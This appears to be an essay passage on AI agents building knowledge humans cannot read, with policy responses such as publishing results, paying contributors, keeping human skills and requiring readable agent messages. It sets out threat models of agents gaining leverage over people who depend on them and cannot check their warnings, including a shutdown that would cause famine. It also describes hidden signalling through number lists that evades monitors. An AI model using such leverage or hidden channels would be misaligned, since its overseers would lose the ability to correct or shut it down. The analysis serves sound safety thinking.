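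Private knowledge can build up quickly. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems, and OpenAI published a large set of results on 6 October. The results were private for a time but not separate, since OpenAI's mathematicians could read them. The episode also suggests that a large lead in knowledge does not automatically bring power, because knowing that a conjecture is true gives a company little control over anyone until somebody finds a use for the result.

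Physical experiments would slow the agents down in many fields. If they thought 100 times as fast as people, waiting out a four-month growing season would be like a person waiting about 33 years. Software is the most worrying exception, because a computer can test a program immediately, and someone with a secret way into other people's computers can use it without having to grow anything, find a customer or get a permit.

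The agents at the seed works would also depend on people for fuel, spare parts, land and permission to sell. People could stop the agents by withholding these, but only while the agents still needed them. Agents that ran their own mines, power stations and factories would need much less from anyone else.

People might also come to depend on the agents. Suppose the agents' seed doubled harvests and the region's population grew to match. The owner could still legally shut the agents down, but doing so would cause a famine. Neither the owner nor the government could check the agents' warnings about what would happen without them, so the agents could have a good deal of power without owning anything.

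Knowledge that people can't read is therefore most likely to be decisive where a small lead wins a contest, as in cyberattacks, or where its holders can act without anyone else's help. In other cases, people are more likely to recover than they would be after displacement, because their own science is intact. Agronomists could immediately return to their less effective treatments, though the harvests might no longer feed the region.

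### Comparing possible responses

Companies could publish their AI systems' discoveries in forms that people can learn. The best evidence that this can work is the network game that Brinkmann and colleagues ran, in which people preserved a machine's strategy. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's AI-written manuscripts as "raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of its latest results.

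That kind of work is expensive. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation committed $15 million in money and other resources to pay mathematicians to evaluate AI research. OpenAI's collection alone contained 719 manuscripts. Spending the whole sum on those would provide about $21,000 per manuscript, or perhaps a month or two of a mathematician's time. Publishing also reveals secrets to competitors, and some discoveries, such as how to make a dangerous virus, are not safe to explain. Explanations also help only if people read them, and few farmers in the bean example did.

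The mathematicians' fund is also an example of a second response, rewarding people for contributing. *Memetic Capture* proposes that AI companies share licensing revenue with human creators. The money would probably come from higher prices for AI services, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a human contribution when most people work with AI. The evidence that such rewards would work is indirect. In the knowledge-collapse model, people put more effort into learning when the reward is greater. But no experiment has shown that payments can sustain a learning network, and paying a writer does not ensure that anyone learns from her.

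Schools, employers and professions could require people to keep practising important skills without AI. The experiments that took AI help away suggest that relying on AI can weaken people's skills, but they do not show how much practice would prevent this. Working without AI would be slower and the results sometimes worse, although trainee doctors could practise on old cases instead of real patients. By Henrich's formula, the hardest skills would decline if only a few enthusiasts practised them. Society could not spare enough learners for every skill, so checking AI systems and producing food should probably take priority over navigating by the stars.

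Governments or developers could also require agents to communicate in language that people can read. This would reduce the risk of separation, but companies that ignored the rule would have an advantage, because agents can work faster without words. Readable messages can also hide things, as when one model passed a fondness for owls to another through lists of numbers.

People would also have to read the messages. If a million agents each wrote 1,000 words a day, it would take more than 8,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, to read it all. People could read a sample or have other AI systems look for problems, but then they would have to trust those systems.

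Some of these responses are more urgent than others. A company can explain a stored proof years after its discovery, but people who have a skill must pass it on before they retire. Keeping readable records is the most urgent, because reasons that agents never wrote down may be very hard to reconstruct.
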